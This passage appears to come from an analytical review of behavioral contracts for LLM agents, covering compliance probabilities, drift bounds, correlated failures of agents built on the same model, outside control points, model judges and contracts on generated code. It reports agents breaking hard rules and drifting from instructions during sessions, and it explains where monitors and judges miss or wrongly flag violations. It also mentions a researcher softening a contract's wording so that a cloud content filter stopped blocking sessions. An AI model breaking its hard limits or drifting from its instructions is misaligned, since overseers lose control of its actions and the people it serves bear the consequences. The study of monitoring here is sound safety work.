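The parameter p is the required probability. Bhardwaj suggests at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses and perhaps 0.90 for an adviser. The tolerance δ is the share of soft conditions that may fail at any one step, and k is the number of steps allowed for recovery. With ten soft conditions, δ = 0.1 and k = 2, one soft violation at a time is always acceptable. If two conditions fail at step 7, the number failing must fall to one or zero by step 9.

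An agent can break the same one of the ten conditions at every step and still satisfy the soft guarantee, because S(t) never falls below 0.9. Meyer treated every violation as a bug, but this definition also permits hard violations in up to 1 per cent of sessions when p = 0.99. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of sessions are free of hard violations, a developer would need 299 independent sessions without one. Thirty such sessions would show only about 90 per cent.

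### Fifty steps

If each step meets its contract with probability 0.99, independently of the others, fifty steps all do so with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

For a hundred steps, the probability is 0.37. Recovery improves these figures for soft conditions. If a correction succeeds with probability r, a step leaves a lasting violation with probability 0.01 × (1 − r):

| Violations corrected | Fifty steps without a lasting violation |
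|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 17% | 66% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 95% | 98% |

Bhardwaj measured recovery rates of 17 per cent for Mistral Large 3 and 50 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered every time.

With r = 0.95, recovery makes the decay 20 times slower, but the decay is still exponential. Bhardwaj describes recovery as making it linear, but only his lower bound, 1 − T × 0.01 × (1 − r), is linear. That bound reaches zero after 2,000 steps, when the actual probability is 0.37, the same as after 100 steps without recovery.

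Asking the model to try again does not help with hard conditions, because it cannot undo a payment. For fifty steps to meet every hard condition with probability 0.99, each step must do so with probability 0.9998, which allows about one failure in 5,000 steps.

Independence matters here as much as it did for missed pedestrians. Without assuming it, we know only that fifty steps, each 99 per cent reliable, will all succeed with a probability between 0.50 and 0.99. The probability is 0.50 if no two steps ever fail in the same session, and 0.99 if all fifty steps always fail together.

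### Agents that fail together

Bhardwaj applies the same multiplication to several agents in a chain. Five agents that each meet their contract with probability 0.95, with four handoffs that each succeed with probability 0.98, have a combined probability of 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.71. He warns that this figure would be too high for agents that share a model.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the independence assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. Ordinary code scored the results. Two copies of the same model failed together on 90.0 per cent of the tasks on which at least one of them failed. If each copy meets its contract on 61 per cent of tasks, a rate from the same study, the difference is large:

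| Outcome | If failures were independent | With the measured overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 37% | 59% |
| Both fail | 15% | 37% |

A chain succeeds only if both agents do, so when they tend to fail on the same tasks, multiplying their success rates underestimates how often the chain succeeds. This is the reverse of the earlier warning. A reviewer or backup is useful only if it succeeds where the first agent fails, and a second copy of the same model rarely does. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the tendency to fail together, but choosing one from a different company brought no further significant improvement.

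### The bound on drift

Agents can also depart gradually from their instructions during a long session. Bhardwaj measures this with a drift score D from 0 to 1, which combines the share of violated conditions with the difference between the agent's recent mix of actions and that of a compliant session. He assumes that at each step the score changes by

α − γD + noise,

where α is the natural rate of drift and γ the strength of recovery. The score then settles around α/γ. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2, for example, the long-run average is 0.1. A further formula limits how often the noise takes the score far above this average.

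The theorem bounds drift only if agents behave this way. If γ is greater than α, it guarantees that average drift is below 1, which means little because the drift score cannot exceed 1. The bound is useful only when γ is many times larger than α, and developers have to measure both.

Bhardwaj looked for this pattern in sessions of 12 turns, or exchanges with the user. A drift score that starts at 0 should rise fastest at first and then level off. GPT-5.2's score instead stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169 by the twelfth. The contract had 12 conditions, so these scores correspond to about one violated condition per turn at first and two at the end. Drift stayed below 0.27 for all four models tested, but GPT-5.2's score was still rising when the sessions ended, so it is unclear whether it would have leveled off. Bhardwaj reported no drift scores for agents without a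 contract, so his prediction that their drift would keep growing remains untested.

### What the experiments found

The paper's benchmark has 200 scenarios, including financial advice, healthcare and a three-agent loan pipeline. Each scenario is a prepared record of five to eight steps with the violations already marked, and no language model runs during the test. The checking program found every marked violation. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this result shows the program implements the contract language correctly, but does not show that it would catch every violation by a live agent.

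For the main live experiment, seven models from six companies acted as financial advisers. Each completed 30 six-turn sessions with a contract and 30 without. These are the results for four of them and the average for all seven:

| Model | Hard conditions met, without → with contract | Soft violations per session, without → with contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 0.00 → 6.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.4% → 94.6% | 0.30 → 6.50 |
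| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.7% → 100% | 0.00 → 5.23 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 83.8% → 88.2% | 0.20 → 6.83 |
| Average of seven | 96.1% → 97.3% | 0.10 → 6.15 |

Bhardwaj concludes that contracts reveal 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts "miss entirely". But he obtained the low counts for agents without contracts by running their sessions through the same checks afterwards. If those checks worked, these agents committed almost no soft violations, and the agents with contracts committed more.

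The checks may not have worked the same way in both cases. For Llama without a contract, the paper reports no soft violations but only 98.7 per cent soft compliance, and these figures cannot both be right. GPT-5.2's results are also suspiciously regular. They are consistent with exactly six violations in 28 of its 30 sessions and seven in the other two, as if one condition had failed in nearly every turn. A badly worded condition could explain this pattern as easily as bad behaviour by the model.

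The improvement in hard conditions is more believable, though it was statistically significant only for Claude and Mistral. Only the contracted agents had the rules in their prompts, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of enforcing the rules from the effect of stating them. Even with a contract, Claude averaged 1.93 hard violations per session and Mistral averaged 4.23, and a single hard violation is enough for a breach.

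Checking a contract added less than 10 milliseconds per action for simple tests, such as comparing a number with a limit. Judging a condition about tone requires a call to another model, and each recovery attempt requires another call to the agent's model. Bhardwaj puts a typical model call at 100 to 2,000 milliseconds.

The contract also triggered the harmful-content filter on Microsoft's cloud service, which hosted the models. The filter blocked 40 to 60 per cent of legitimate sessions because the rules contained words such as "prohibited". Bhardwaj chose a less restrictive filter and softened the wording.

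### A control point outside the agent

In Bhardwaj's live experiments, the monitor recorded hard violations but did not try to correct them. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) puts the check before the action. The model only proposes actions, and ordinary code outside the model authorises each one, refuses it or waits for a person's approval.

For a spending limit of $500, the payment routine can have the precondition

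spent + amount ≤ 500.

If the routine refuses any payment that would raise spent above 500 and adds each accepted amount to spent, then spent ≤ 500 is an invariant. Hoare's rule for assignment is enough to prove this. The proof doesn't depend on probability or on what the model writes, so the limit holds for any number of steps. It assumes that every payment goes through this routine and that no other payment is processed between the test and the update.

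Song also sets rules for delegation. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent may do only what both the first agent and the original user are allowed to do. Bhardwaj's conditions for combining agents are less suitable here, because they forbid the first agent any action that the second may not take. Under those conditions, an agent that reads customer records could not pass a summary to an agent without access to the records.

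Song's evidence is slight. One case study examines a program that allocates electricity to data centres and contains no language model. When the record for one site was missing, the original version counted that site's capacity as zero and reported a false shortage of 200 kilowatts, while the version with a contract reported insufficient evidence. Reporting insufficient evidence when a record is missing is a sensible rule, but the study tested it on only three cases.

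The other case study uses invented numbers to show how an average can hide a serious fault. A new prompt raises an agent's overall score from 91.0 to 93.5 per cent (the table's counts give 95.5) but lets through three reviews that contain personal data. Song would block that release because he requires every safety case to succeed in all of several repeated trials. But with 20 cases and five trials each, an agent that leaks data in 1 per cent of trials would pass 37 per cent of the time, if the trials are independent.

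Similar control points have performed well in tests on faults that their developers planted. *WebAgents* (2026) reports that a system blocked all 716 violations and accepted all 295 harmless controls in tests that used predictable stand-ins for outside services. Gupta's program in *ToolContractGate* (2026) compares agents' requests with approved descriptions of the tools they call. It flagged all 35 faulty requests but blocked only 29, marking the rest for review or with a warning. It blocked none of the ten safe requests. The program can miss a change in a tool's meaning when the format stays the same, such as a switch from dollars to euros in the prices it returns.

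This kind of check also suits limits on time and computing resources, although *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that stopping a model in the middle of a reply would need support from its provider. Somebody also has to turn written rules into code. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes contracts for agents' tools in which a program confirms that each quotation from the documentation is genuine, but a person or a model still has to decide what the quotation requires. Some conditions come from developers' comments that agents never see, which would make them hidden clauses in Meyer's sense.

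### When another model is the judge

Code can check that a reply has the right format, that an action is on the permitted list and that a cited document exists, but not whether the document supports the claim or whether a summary is faithful. Developers often use a second language model to judge these conditions. Nobody can define "faithful" in code, so the judge is also a learned component without a full specification, and developers can only measure how often it agrees with people.

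Bhardwaj used GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven models under test, to judge all 12 conditions after every turn. To calibrate it, he designed a comparison with a human expert on 7,200 judgements from 100 sessions, with a target Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75.

Even a judge that met this target would make many mistakes. Suppose the judge and the expert each find a violation in 10 per cent of judgements, roughly the rate in the contracted sessions. A kappa of 0.75 then means they disagree on 4.5 per cent of judgements. In a six-turn session, which contains 72 judgements, the judge would report about seven violations and disagree with the expert about three times. A monitor that stopped the agent at every reported violation would often stop it wrongly and would also miss real violations.

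People also disagree with each other, as the researchers who classified contracts from Stack Overflow did at first. When a condition uses an undefined word like "faithful", some of the disagreement between a judge and an expert may therefore come from the condition's wording.

Repeating the judgement with another copy of the same model may not help much. The study of paired agents suggests that copies would share mistakes, though it did not test judges. Song accepts model judges for quality but wants code to check every safety rule. Code checks work for an email address, which has a recognisable pattern, but less well for a sentence that identifies somebody by their job and street.

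### Contracts on code that a model writes

Song points out that an agent that writes software needs one contract for its own conduct and another for the software. The contract for the software can be an ordinary one. Once the model has written a routine, developers can test it like any other, or prove that it meets its postcondition for every permitted input. Such a proof is valid regardless of how often the model writes bad code.

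*VibeContract* (Wang, 2026) proposes that a model first break a request into tasks and write a contract for each. A developer checks the contracts, and the model then writes code to satisfy them. Wang asked GPT-5.2 Instant to "Build an ATM Java project for me". The first version let a program create a bank account with a negative balance. Given four preconditions and four postconditions for creating an account, the model produced code that rejects negative balances, empty account numbers and invalid PINs.

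Wang checked the eight conditions by hand and declared them correct, but one of them, the precondition `this.balance >= 0`, is wrong. Here `this.balance` is the balance stored in the new account, which Java sets to 0 before the routine runs, so the precondition is always true. It should have been `balance >= 0`, which refers to the amount the caller supplies. As written, the contract allows a caller to supply −50, and the postconditions then require the stored balance to be both −50 and at least 0, which is impossible. A verifier would have exposed the contradiction, though the generated code happens to test the right value.

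This single example doesn't show how often contracts improve generated code. Asking the model to validate all inputs might also have fixed the account routine. The eight conditions also don't prevent a customer from withdrawing more than the account holds. Wang leaves that kind of rule to future work. If the model misunderstands the request, it may make the same mistake in both the contract and the code, and proving that they agree won't reveal it.
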